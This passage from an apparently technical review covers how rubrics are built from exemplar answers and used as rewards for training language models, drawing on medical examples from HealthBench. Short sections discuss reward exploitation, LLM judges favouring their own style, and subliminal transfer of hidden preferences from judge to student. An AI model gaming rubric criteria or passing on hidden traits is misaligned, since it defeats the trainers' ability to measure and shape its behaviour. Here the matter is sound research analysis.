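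Chance could explain part of the differences. With 1,000 prompts, 3.9 points is about two standard errors if the two results are independent. On HealthBench, the policy fine-tuned on exemplars scores 0.2999 in one of the paper's tables and 0.3094 in another, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The 0.024 drop with off-policy pairs is more than twice that discrepancy. So the evidence that exemplar pairs alone are a poor substitute for on-policy pairs is somewhat stronger than the evidence about what the combined model learned.

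### Would more data solve the problem?

Other developers have trained good reward models on answers that did not come from the policy. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data, and language models guided by those human judgements handled much of the rest. The largest reward models had 8 billion parameters, and one used the same Llama model as the health experiment.

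Style biased that model's judgments much less. In the hard condition of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the worse answer is presented more elaborately. The new model chose the better answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor of the same size. Liu and colleagues also used the new model to train a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which started with an average score of 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model raised the average to 40.9, while training with an older Skywork reward model lowered it to 31.6.

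These results show that a Bradley-Terry model can learn from other models' answers and still guide a policy, though the test favoured it in two ways. The prompts for reinforcement learning came from the same pool as the preference data, and the chat benchmarks rely on AI judges, which style can sway. Fein and colleagues still found overcorrected length bias and sensitivity to style in reward models, including some from this series.

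The improvement also depended on curation. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to beat a model trained on the small initial set. With curated data, about 290,000 pairs were enough to surpass the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Even this curated set was 29 times the size of the largest set in the health experiment. Zhang and colleagues accept that Bradley-Terry models generalise better with larger and more varied datasets, but argue that specialised fields such as healthcare rarely have data on that scale, whereas a rubric can express a general principle after a few examples. A general reward model such as Skywork's might also work on medical prompts, but their comparison doesn't include one.

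The comparison with rubrics is also weak because the graders differed greatly in capability. When trained with rubrics drawn from strong and varied exemplars, the same policy scored 0.3513 on HealthBench, well above its score with any of the three reward models. But the rubric proposer, GPT-4.1, and the verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, are both far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on at most 10,000 pairs.

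Results from another task suggest how much the strength of the scoring model could matter. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular user. A Bradley-Terry model fine-tuned for the study from Llama-3.1-8B was right 58% to 61% of the time, depending on the subject. Skywork's reward model, also built on Llama-3.1-8B, was right 67% to 72% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge without special training, 72% to 76%. Some of the rubrics' advantage on HealthBench may likewise come from the stronger models behind them. Having GPT-4.1-mini score the same answers without a rubric would help to separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the models.

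## Why would a rubric leave artifacts behind, and where does it leak?

Zhang and colleagues write that rubric rewards ignore irrelevant features of the exemplars "by design". Four parts of the design could have this effect. The proposer reduces the exemplars to a few written criteria, the verifier grades without seeing the exemplars, each verdict is only yes or no, and training reinforces the policy's own text. None of these guarantees the result, because style can get into the criteria, the verdicts, or whatever the rubric leaves out.

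### One sentence, four steps

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows what each step removes. The prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a history of pain at the inner corner of the eye. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous clot in a vein behind the eyes. Both score 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone. One answer's "Immediate management" line lists "urgent contrast CT or MRI/MRV; high-dose IV antibiotics; consider anticoagulation" and draining the source of infection. The other doesn't mention imaging.

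Given both answers, GPT-4.1 then revised the rubric, which now had 12 criteria with a total weight of 27. A new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging is necessary to confirm the diagnosis. The first answer scored 25 on the revised rubric and the second scored 22.

| Feature of the line | In the revised rubric? |
|---|---|
| Urgent CT or MRI scan | Yes, new, weight 2 |
| High-dose antibiotics | Yes, weight raised from 1 to 2 |
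| Possible anticoagulation | No |
| Draining the source of infection | No |
| The label "Immediate management" | No |
| Clipped phrases and semicolons | No |

The layout is gone, but so are two pieces of medical advice. The rubric keeps only what the proposer selects for a criterion, and that may not match what makes the answer good. GPT-4.1 also added that the scan's purpose is to confirm the diagnosis, whereas the exemplar lists the scan under management.

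The verifier receives the user's prompt, the policy's answer and the rubric, but not the exemplar, so it can reward resemblance to the exemplar only if a criterion describes that resemblance. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested a related safeguard, hiding each answer's source from the verifier, when training a small model with rubrics on mathematics. Revealing the source lowered the trained model's accuracy on a competition test from 65.0% to 61.8%.

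The yes-or-no verdict removes more. A rollout that says "she needs a scan today to confirm this" earns the same two points as one with a bulleted imaging protocol. With the weights in this rubric, an answer can receive only 28 different scores, which is less than five bits of information.

Finally, the update adjusts only tokens that the policy wrote, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains on the exemplar's own tokens.

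A Bradley-Terry reward model offers some of the same protection because it also scores only the policy's own text. But a preference for style can go unnoticed in its parameters, whereas a person can read and edit the dozen sentences in a rubric. Most of the filtering therefore has to happen in the first step, when the criteria are written.

Comparing two exemplars helps with that step. The proposer looks for differences between them, and headings that both use are not a difference. This works best when both answers come from the same model. Answers from different models differ in style as well as content, so the proposer has to decide which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues tell it to write criteria about how well an answer responds to the prompt, but they do not tell it to ignore length or layout.

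### How much of an answer's wording does a rubric carry?

In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a health question from HealthBench with either a reference answer or the question's rubric. They then measured the probability the model assigned to the reference answer and to other good answers written by GPT-4.1. The table converts their results into a typical (geometric mean) probability per token.

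| Model was shown | Reference answer | Other good answers |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | 68% | 21% |
| The rubric | 10% | 20% |

When a model had seen the reference answer, it gave that answer's tokens 3.3 times the probability it gave the tokens of other good answers. When it was given the rubric instead, the reference answer's tokens were only half as probable as the others', so the rubric evidently carried little information about the reference answer's wording.

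This supports the idea that a rubric can describe quality without prescribing a text. It is weaker evidence about rubrics drawn from exemplars, because physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics rather than extracting them from the reference answers. A proposer that sees an exemplar has more opportunity to copy. Bablani and colleagues also used the rubrics as extra context for a teacher model, not as a reward, and did not measure whether the trained models' style resembled that of the reference answers.

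### Criteria that specify form

Some criteria explicitly require a style. For a question about a child with eczema, one of Zhang and colleagues' rubrics requires an answer that is "organized logically, with clear separation between diagnosis, reasoning, differential diagnoses" and any disclaimers. Well-ordered paragraphs could meet this criterion, but headings are more likely to pass the verifier's check. If the exemplars had headings, training on this criterion could reintroduce them.

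The proposer can also add its own habits to the rubric. In the thrombosis example, two of the 27 points are for a medical disclaimer or advice to seek care, the same number as for the scan. Neither exemplar earned those points. The criterion was already in the initial rubric, before GPT-4.1 had seen any exemplar.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their health rubrics contain diverse, concrete criteria rather than superficial stylistic ones. They built the rubrics from four pairs of strong and diverse exemplars, then grouped the capabilities that the criteria test into 20 types using hierarchical K-means, an algorithm that sorts items by similarity. Most types concern medical reasoning, such as explaining causes, calculating doses, interpreting laboratory values and ruling out alternatives, though one is structured and logically clear presentation.

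The clustering shows that these rubrics are not mainly lists of formatting rules, but counting only one of the 20 types as form understates its role. Four other types cover cautious phrasing, safety disclaimers, leaving out irrelevant material, and keeping to a required structure or format. Some of these also affect quality, since overconfidence makes a medical answer worse. The types differ in size, so these five may not make up a quarter of the criteria.

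Describing criteria as capabilities also hides some of their stylistic content. For example, a criterion for a "concise" answer falls under "systematic information filtering". The clustering covers only the text of the criteria, so it cannot show how the verifier applied them or what the trained policy's answers looked like. It also doesn't show which criteria came from the exemplars.

A second analysis in the same paper comes closer to answering that last question. GPT-4.1 listed the changes between initial health rubrics and versions revised with one pair of exemplars. Only 2.1% of the changes required a particular structure or format, and 0.5% concerned communication or tone. Another 11.7% moved a rubric's focus from superficial qualities to substantive ones. This is better evidence that the first step filters out style, though GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics it compared.

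The largest category, at 16.7%, required explicit statements or justifications. In the thrombosis rubric, for example, "states it is a medical emergency" became "explicitly states it is a medical emergency". Such criteria are about content, but they favour answers that spell everything out, which is one reason answers can grow longer during training.

### Criteria that fix one approach

Whoever writes an exemplar often has to choose between equally good methods. Hong and colleagues warn that criteria drawn from a single answer reflect that choice and may penalize other valid solutions. In their mathematics experiments, training helped much less with one teacher answer per problem than with four.

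This leak is harder to spot than a demand for headings because the criterion appears to test subject matter. One of Zhang and colleagues' rubrics, for a question about treating a child with cancer in both eyes, requires the answer to say when to fit an artificial eye after surgery, for example four to six weeks later. An answer could give an excellent treatment plan and still fail this criterion. Another rubric, for a dehydrated infant, requires fluid at 180 mL an hour for the first hour and 84 mL an hour for the next five. If a different schedule were equally safe, the criterion would train the policy to treat the exemplar's schedule as the only right one.

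Revision sometimes corrects this. About 5.6% of the changes in the one-pair analysis broadened a criterion to accept several approaches. But the proposer has to recognise that an alternative is valid, which is hard if no exemplar uses it.

### A verifier with biases of its own

The verifier reads the policy's whole answer but not the exemplar, so the answer's style can affect the verdict even when the criterion is neutral.

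*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether judges favour their own writing when they grade one criterion at a time. Twelve models graded their own answers and one another's. For each judge, the researchers divided how often it wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

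On IFEval, which has instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", Pombal and colleagues found that eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but the effect was statistically significant for only two judges. On a programming benchmark, where each unit test served as a criterion, most judges clearly favoured themselves. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although its errors were rare, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Harder cases explain part of that ratio, but when answers were grouped into four bands by difficulty, it was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest.

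HealthBench has no certain verdicts to check against, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges. After adjusting for each judge's usual leniency, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points too high out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points too high. The Llama and Claude judges did not favor themselves on this benchmark. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and for those that describe a fault than for criteria about accuracy. On IFEval, judges that compared two answers directly were much more biased than judges that used rubrics, and a majority vote across five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

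These results concern evaluation, and their effect on training would be less direct. GRPO compares rollouts from a single policy, so equal leniency towards all of them cancels out. But if the verifier is more lenient towards rollouts that resemble its own writing, the policy could drift towards the verifier's style. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward exploitation, but leave training experiments to future work.

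The risk is greatest when one model has several roles. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the teacher wrote the exemplars and the rubrics, and also judged the answers. A teacher biased toward its own style could then reward that style when judging, even if the rubric's criteria leave it out.

### Can a judge pass on a trait that is unrelated to the task?

Earlier work on *subliminal learning* found that a model can pick up another model's favourite animal by training on number sequences the other model wrote. Two papers from 2026 test whether a judge can also pass on its traits to a student that trains only on its own text.

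*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as student and one as judge. The student wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge scored each continuation by how much its probability under the judge model rose when a system prompt told the judge that it loved cats, lions or pandas. For each sequence, the highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer.

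The researchers trained one student on these labels and another on the reversed labels, then asked each to choose a favourite animal from five. They used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on the pairs. The table shows the gap between the two students' preferences for the target animal, on the paper's scale.

| Target | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Round 2 | DPO, round 1 | Round 2 |
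|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

After one round of DPO, the student with the normal labels was more likely than the other student to choose the target on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. A result of 50% would mean no difference. A second round, in which the trained students wrote new continuations, strengthened the effect with fine-tuning and weakened it with DPO.

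Most developers do not have judges score answers in this way, so Magistrali and colleagues also asked the judge to name the answer that better reflected its inner preferences. Transfer through these stated choices was weak and inconsistent. When only a system prompt made the judge biased, the student with the normal labels came out ahead on 0%, 12% and 34% of questions, the opposite of what transfer would produce. When the researchers had also trained the judge to have the bias, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%.

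*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B students with GRPO, the algorithm used in most rubric training. Each student wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student that had been given a favourite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning, and the reward was the log probability it assigned to the list. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite animal.

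Two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals gave 48 combinations. Two failed because the student wrote too few valid lists. Reliable transfer appeared in 18 of the other 46, always in the judge's direction, and 17 of these passed a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. The shifts were small: after 80 training steps, the odds of one animal's name over the other's differed between the twin runs by about 2% to 18%. The animal the students actually named seldom changed, and no such change survived correction for multiple tests.

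The preference transferred through incidental patterns in the answers. Judges with a preference for an animal gave higher scores to invented words containing letters from its name, or to lists with larger or smaller numbers. If reinforcing those answers also made the animal's name more probable in the student, the preference transferred. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested. Replacing the scores with fixed ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the answers was enough to transfer the preference.

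They also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, in 12 combinations. By the end of training, four combinations showed transfer in the judge's direction and two in the opposite direction. In three combinations, all with Qwen, the answers implied by the student's probabilities shifted in the judge's direction during training, by at most one percentage point.

Neither paper tested rubric verdicts. The main judges in both scored whole texts by their probability, and the judge that stated its choices made an overall comparison. Rubric verdicts should leave less room for such signals, since rollouts with the same verdicts get the same score. A hidden preference could then affect training only by changing a borderline verdict. The verifier is also usually a different model from the policy, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family in any of 46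 combinations, or from larger judges in 16 tests. The most worrying set-up would be a policy graded by a copy of itself on vague criteria.

The trait in these experiments belongs to the judge. A model that only supplies exemplars can't pass on a trait the way a judge can, because it can influence the policy only through the criteria.

### Features that no criterion mentions

Training can make headings more common even when the rubric doesn't mention them. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so features that tend to occur alongside rewarded ones also become more common.

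Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to the thrombosis question, eight with headings and eight without, and their scores differ only on the imaging criterion. Six of the answers with headings mention a scan, as do two of the plain ones. Half the answers pass, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each fail −1. The answers with headings average +0.5 and the plain ones −0.5, so the update makes headings more likely even though the rubric has no criterion for them.

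This pressure ends once plain answers mention the scan equally often. By then headings may be the norm, and only the weak KL penalty pushes the policy back toward its old style. The policy has copied nothing in this case, but it may look as if it has if the exemplars' authors also tend to write thorough answers with headings.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to have measured how closely the style of rubric-trained policies matches that of their exemplars in open-ended writing. Zhang and colleagues report win rates and benchmark scores, which don't measure stylistic similarity. Hong and colleagues found that in mathematics, the student's token overlap with its teacher rose early in rubric training and then fell, but they leave open-ended tasks to future work.

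A direct test would need exemplars that differ in style and nothing else:

1. Take one set of strong answers and rewrite each in two styles, for instance style A with headings and bullet points and style B in plain paragraphs. Check that both versions contain the same facts.
2. Have the same proposer write one set of rubrics from the A versions and another from the B versions.
3. Train copies of the same policy on each set, with the same verifier and several random seeds.
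4. On new prompts, measure headings, lists, length and grammatical patterns in the policies' answers.
5. Divide the difference between the A-trained and B-trained policies by the difference between the A and B exemplars.

Suppose 90% of A exemplars and 10% of B exemplars have headings, and training raises the policies' use of headings from 20% to 42% with A rubrics and to 34% with B rubrics. The policies differ by 8 points and the exemplars by 80, so 10% of the stylistic difference has passed through the rubrics. The increase shared by both policies must have another cause, such as the verifier's preferences or the link between headings and thoroughness. Comparing a single policy with its exemplars would not separate this shared increase from the style that passed through the rubrics.

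Fine-tuning directly on the A and B answers should transfer most of the difference, which would give a benchmark for the rubric runs. Repeating those runs without any criteria about form would show how much of the leak those criteria cause. Replacing the verifier with one from another model family would mainly test whether the verifier causes the increase that both policies share, since both are trained with the same one. Having the verifier grade pairs of answers with identical content in the two styles, much as the reward-model test RM-Bench does, would measure its bias before any training.

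## How is a rubric drawn out of strong answers?

Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the proposer, which writes rubric criteria from the user's prompt alone, then revises them after comparing strong answers to that prompt. Other developers give the proposer a single reference answer, a set of faulty answers, or a pair with one answer marked as the winner. The choice of input affects both how useful the rubric is and which artifacts can get into it.

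### Writing the first rubric

Zhang and colleagues instruct the proposer to list everything a perfect answer would include, down to the reasoning that supports its conclusions, as yes-or-no criteria. The main writing rules are these:

- Each criterion tests one thing. Saying that George Washington was the first US president and saying that he served two terms are two criteria.
- Each criterion contains all the information needed to grade it. It should state that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, not just ask whether the answer names the capital.
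- The verifier can check it without a search. A criterion about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics has to list the winners.
- It is specific and objective. "Exactly three examples" is acceptable, but "accurate" is too vague.
- Criteria do not overlap, so no error costs points twice.
- They cover different kinds of information and do more than list things to mention.
- A yes always counts in the answer's favour.
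- The model being graded should fail about half of them.

Weights run from 1 to 3. A criterion gets a 3 if failing it would frustrate the user or make the answer completely wrong, and a 1 if failing it would hardly matter.

Self-contained criteria let a weaker model do the grading. If a criterion names the treatment for a disease, GPT-4.1-mini only has to check the answer against it. But any mistake the proposer makes becomes part of the reward.

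A target failure rate of about half suits GRPO, which learns from a criterion only when rollouts differ on it. If each rollout has a 95% chance of passing a criterion, all 16 rollouts in a group pass it 44% of the time. With a 50% chance, this almost never happens. But the target only covers the share of criteria that fail, so a policy could meet it by always failing the same half, and would then learn nothing. The proposer also has to guess which criteria the policy will fail, because it has not seen any of the policy's answers.

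### Refining it by comparison

Zhang and colleagues call the revision step *refinement-through-differentiation*. The proposer receives the prompt, the current rubric and two answers, and is told that the rubric does not yet separate high-quality answers well enough. It looks for differences between the answers and returns a complete new rubric that follows the same writing rules. It can add, reword, split or delete criteria. Of the changes analyzed in health rubrics, 8.9% adjusted weights or scoring, 7.2% split up a complex criterion, 6.2% replaced vague language and 4.4% removed redundancy.

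The proposer is not given the two answers' scores or told which answer is better. It has to decide whether each difference between them matters and which answer that difference favours.

One comparison uses only two answers. To use more, Zhang and colleagues repeat the step in a loop:

1. Collect a pool of strong answers to the prompt. The most varied pool had 16 answers per prompt, from a list of 16 leading models.
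2. Have the proposer write the initial rubric from the prompt alone.
3. Score every answer in the pool with the current rubric.
4. Take the two highest-scoring answers.
5. Have the proposer compare them and revise the rubric.
6. Go back to step 3. The longer version of the procedure uses four pairs.

The answers are scored again after each revision because changing the rubric can change their ranking. If a new criterion lowers the score of one of the top two answers, a close competitor may replace it. Rescoring therefore keeps the comparisons among the answers that the current rubric ranks highest. Policies trained with the resulting rubrics were better than those trained with the initial ones.

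The loop requires twice as much grading as training does. Scoring 16 answers per prompt in each of four rounds takes 320,000 gradings for 5,000 prompts. Training takes 160,000, with two passes through the prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt each time. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to break ties for the top two places or what to do if the same pair comes out on top again, so anyone repeating the procedure has to decide both.

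A more basic weakness is that the current rubric is used to select the answers that will improve it. If the initial rubric contains a mistaken criterion, an excellent answer that fails that criterion may never reach the top two, in which case the proposer won't receive the evidence against it.

### A medical rubric before and after

The table paraphrases the whole rubric for the cavernous sinus thrombosis question, before and after one round of refinement.

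| Criterion | Initial weight | Revised weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses cavernous sinus thrombosis | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| States that it is an emergency | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Links the eye-corner pain and decongestant use to sinusitis (revised: or to an infected tear sac) | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Attributes the double vision to the sixth cranial nerve | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
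| Explains the congested optic disc by poor venous drainage or pressure | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Attributes the chills to systemic infection (revised: to sepsis caused by the thrombosis) | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a medical disclaimer or advice to seek care | 2 | 2 | No | No |
| Mentions orbital cellulitis as an alternative | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions high-dose intravenous antibiotics (revised: as the main initial treatment) | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
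| Says that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis | – | 2 | Yes | No |
| Notes that other cranial nerves may be affected | – | 1 | Yes | No |
| Avoids an incorrect main diagnosis | – | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Total for answer 1 | 18/20 | 25/27 | | |
| Total for answer 2 | 18/20 | 22/27 | | |

Some of the changes clearly improve the rubric. The second answer traces the illness to an infected tear sac, and the revised third criterion accepts that explanation as well as sinusitis. Other changes break the writing rules. "Avoids an incorrect main diagnosis" largely repeats the first criterion, so an answer with the wrong diagnosis now loses 6 of 27 points for one error, compared with 3 of 20 before the revision.

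The disclaimer shows the weakness in how the loop selects answers. A third answer that matched these two and added a disclaimer would have scored 20 out of 20, guaranteeing it a place in the comparison.

### Quality or accident?

Imaging and the other cranial nerves account for the entire three-point difference between the answers.

The imaging criterion mostly concerns quality. The symptoms only suggest the diagnosis, and a reader who acts on the answer needs to know that a scan must confirm it quickly. The criterion's examples of suitable scans, contrast CT or MRI/MRV, come from the exemplar, but they are only examples, so an answer recommending another suitable scan could still pass. The strongest objection is that the user asked only for the likely diagnosis, which an answer can get completely right without mentioning a scan.

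The criterion about other cranial nerves looks more like an accident. The nerves it lists do run through the same sinus as the sixth, and knowing this might help someone watch for the illness getting worse. But this patient's symptoms point to the sixth nerve, and mentioning the others hardly strengthens the diagnosis. A policy could earn the point by memorising one sentence about anatomy, though the criterion's low weight of 1 limits the harm.

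The verdict on this criterion is also hard to confirm. The first answer, as Zhang and colleagues print it, mentions only the sixth nerve but still passes. It also passes the criterion about eye-corner pain without mentioning the pain. The printed answers are probably abridged, though grading errors could also explain these verdicts.

One strength of the second answer is that it explains how veins without valves let infection spread backwards from the face to the sinus, which bears directly on why this patient has this disease. GPT-4.1 did not turn that explanation into a criterion. If it had added one with a weight of 3, and only the second answer had passed, the two answers would have tied again at 25 out of 30. The refined scores depend on which differences the proposer turned into criteria, so they are not independent evidence that the first answer is better.

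Counting how many answers in a larger pool meet a criterion would help only a little, because a point that most models make could be essential or just a shared habit like the disclaimer, and a point that only one model makes could be a quirk or the kind of rare strength the procedure is meant to find. Someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether leaving a point out would make the answer worse.

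### Starting from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues give the proposer the question and one reference answer, with no second answer for comparison. They call the reference ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, and tell the proposer to use it only as guidance and not to copy large blocks of it. The proposer may write criteria about style as well as accuracy and completeness.

To measure how much the reference helps, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The generated rubrics came from OpenAI's o3-mini.

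| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark, without a reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with the reference | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, without a reference | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, with the reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the proposer the reference raised the score by 3.9 points. Using the reference to write a rubric also scored 4.2 points higher than showing it to the judge during training, although the rubrics also benefited from o3-mini's knowledge. A different proposer can make up part of the gap without a reference, as GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%.

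A rubric drawn from one reference can also treat the choice made by the reference's author as the only right one. One question in the training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends about 150 as a cautious start. The rubric makes "about 150 mEq" an essential criterion with the highest weight, 5. An answer with careful reasoning for a different partial dose would fail that criterion.

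A reference can also contribute very little to the rubric. For one chemistry question, the reference answer is only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so most of them must have come from the question and the proposer's knowledge. One criterion, with a weight of 4, requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word in the question that is apparently a garbled "emulsifiers".

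*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a reference answer but adds two stages. In the first, several leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write candidate rubrics, and a model merges them into one. In the second, a proposer compares two high-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria that separate them. This is similar to refinement-through-differentiation, except that the proposer does not change the existing criteria. The dataset covers about 110,000 prompts, with more than 30 criteria per prompt on average in medicine and writing. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on rubrics from each stage and tested it on two medical benchmarks.

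| Rubric procedure | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, direct generation | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| + reference answer and writing principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| + merging of several models' rubrics | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| + comparison of two strong answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage raised scores on both benchmarks. The first increase can't be attributed to the reference alone, because the writing principles were added in the same step. The last stage comes closest to testing the effect of comparing exemplars, and it raised scores by 1.2 points on one benchmark and 3.9 on the other.

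The first stage can also introduce artifacts into the rubric, because the proposer is explicitly instructed to write criteria that enforce any "formatting patterns absent from the [Question]" that appear in the reference.

Li and colleagues expect merging to remove the biases of individual models, but their merging rules are better at removing duplicates. The model checks whether each criterion is relevant to the prompt and combines two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing. A criterion that reflects one model's bias therefore stays in the rubric if it looks relevant, though the other criteria reduce its share of the total weight.

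The strong open model Qwen3-235B averaged only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics, so they leave room for models to improve. It is less clear how well rubrics drawn from current answers will grade better ones. *Rubricon* (2026) observes that much of the literature does not test generated rubrics on answers from future, stronger models.

### Learning from faulty answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* builds checklists from weak answers. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reads the answers, writes a checklist of all the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. A checklist can also be written from the instruction alone. Viswanathan and colleagues used both kinds to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on three benchmarks for following instructions.

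| Checklists used in training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Written from the instruction alone | 75.8 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| Written from candidate answers | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

Basing checklists on candidate answers improved scores on two benchmarks and made almost no difference on the third. The IFEval column averages the benchmark's four measures; the paper prints 76.9 for the middle row, but the four scores it lists average 75.8. When Viswanathan and colleagues compared 50 pairs of checklists by hand, they preferred the candidate-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38% of the time. The two kinds differed most in whether each item tested a single thing.

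Weak candidates are unlikely to introduce a stronger model's polished style. They also come from the same family as the policy, so their faults probably resemble its own. But they can't show what separates an excellent answer from a very good one, and the large model's habits can still shape the checklist.

A list of possible failures can also miss an important one. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a requirement with the maximum weight to every checklist. Under this requirement, the answer must address the request directly, contain no irrelevant material, and have a suitable tone.

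Turning faults into separate penalty criteria has been less useful. Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without criteria for pitfalls. They suggest that a model's most common or serious errors are hard for a proposer to anticipate. Faulty candidates show what those errors are. Li and colleagues tried adding penalties with weights from −10 to −1, and the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute this to the verifier's low accuracy on negative criteria, and they ended up using only positive ones. To apply a penalty, the verifier must mark a criterion "met" when the policy has done something wrong, which is easy to get backwards. The rule that a yes always counts in the answer's favour avoids this confusion.

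### Telling the proposer which answer won

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows the proposer a prompt and two or more answers, ranked from best to worst. The proposer writes *hard rules*, which state the prompt's explicit requirements, and *principles*, which describe more general qualities that explain the ranking. A filter then discards rubrics that do not lead a model to choose the preferred answer. The remaining rubrics are used to train a smaller model, which after training writes rubrics from the prompt alone, without exemplars.

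The proposer doesn't have to judge the answers itself because it knows which one won, but it also ends up writing justifications for any bias in the ranking. If the preferred answer won because it was longer, the proposer may attribute the win to a principle such as thoroughness. The filter would not catch this, because the principle does predict the winner. For the medical and scientific prompts, Liu and colleagues ranked the answers with two reward models, one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so those models' style preferences could enter the rubrics. The researchers acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and datasets.

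Hard rules can counteract such biases. In one test case, the user asked for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric listed this limit as a hard rule, and the judge using the rubric chose the shorter answer. Two other judge models preferred an answer that broke the limit, one of them because that answer was more detailed.

A rubric writer and judge, both trained from Qwen3-8B, together averaged 70.1 across a set of reward-model benchmarks. Without this training, Qwen3-8B scored 57.7 when it wrote its own rubrics and judged with them. The difference includes the effect of fine-tuning both models, so it doesn't measure how much the ranked answers contributed.

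Later variants change the proposer's input or the kinds of criteria it may write. In *CDRRM* (2026), the proposer works from structured profiles of the preferred and rejected answers, which could filter out some of their wording before it writes criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) allows criteria about format, style and conciseness alongside correctness, so a difference in layout can become a criterion. *QUBRIC* (2026) contrasts a teacher's answer with the policy's own and also treats what they share as essential. A comparison that used only the differences could miss a vital fact that both answers include.

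### What human experts add

Rubrics generated from the prompt alone differ from those that experts write. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared the two on HealthBench and a set of research questions. The generated rubrics shared little wording with the human ones and matched their meaning only moderately, missing much of the fine clinical detail. Showing the proposer human rubrics for similar questions increased the overlap in wording but did not reliably bring the meaning closer.

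These differences do not necessarily lead to worse training. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, models trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, and those trained with rubrics generated from a reference answer scored 35.9%. The gap is too small to favour either, since what appears to be the same recipe with generated rubrics scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper. The human rubrics had an advantage because they came from the same benchmark as the test. But experts had also contributed to the generated rubrics, because most HealthBench prompts come with an ideal answer that clinicians have vetted. The result suggests that experts can check a reference answer instead of writing every criterion, but it does not show that a proposer can do without them.

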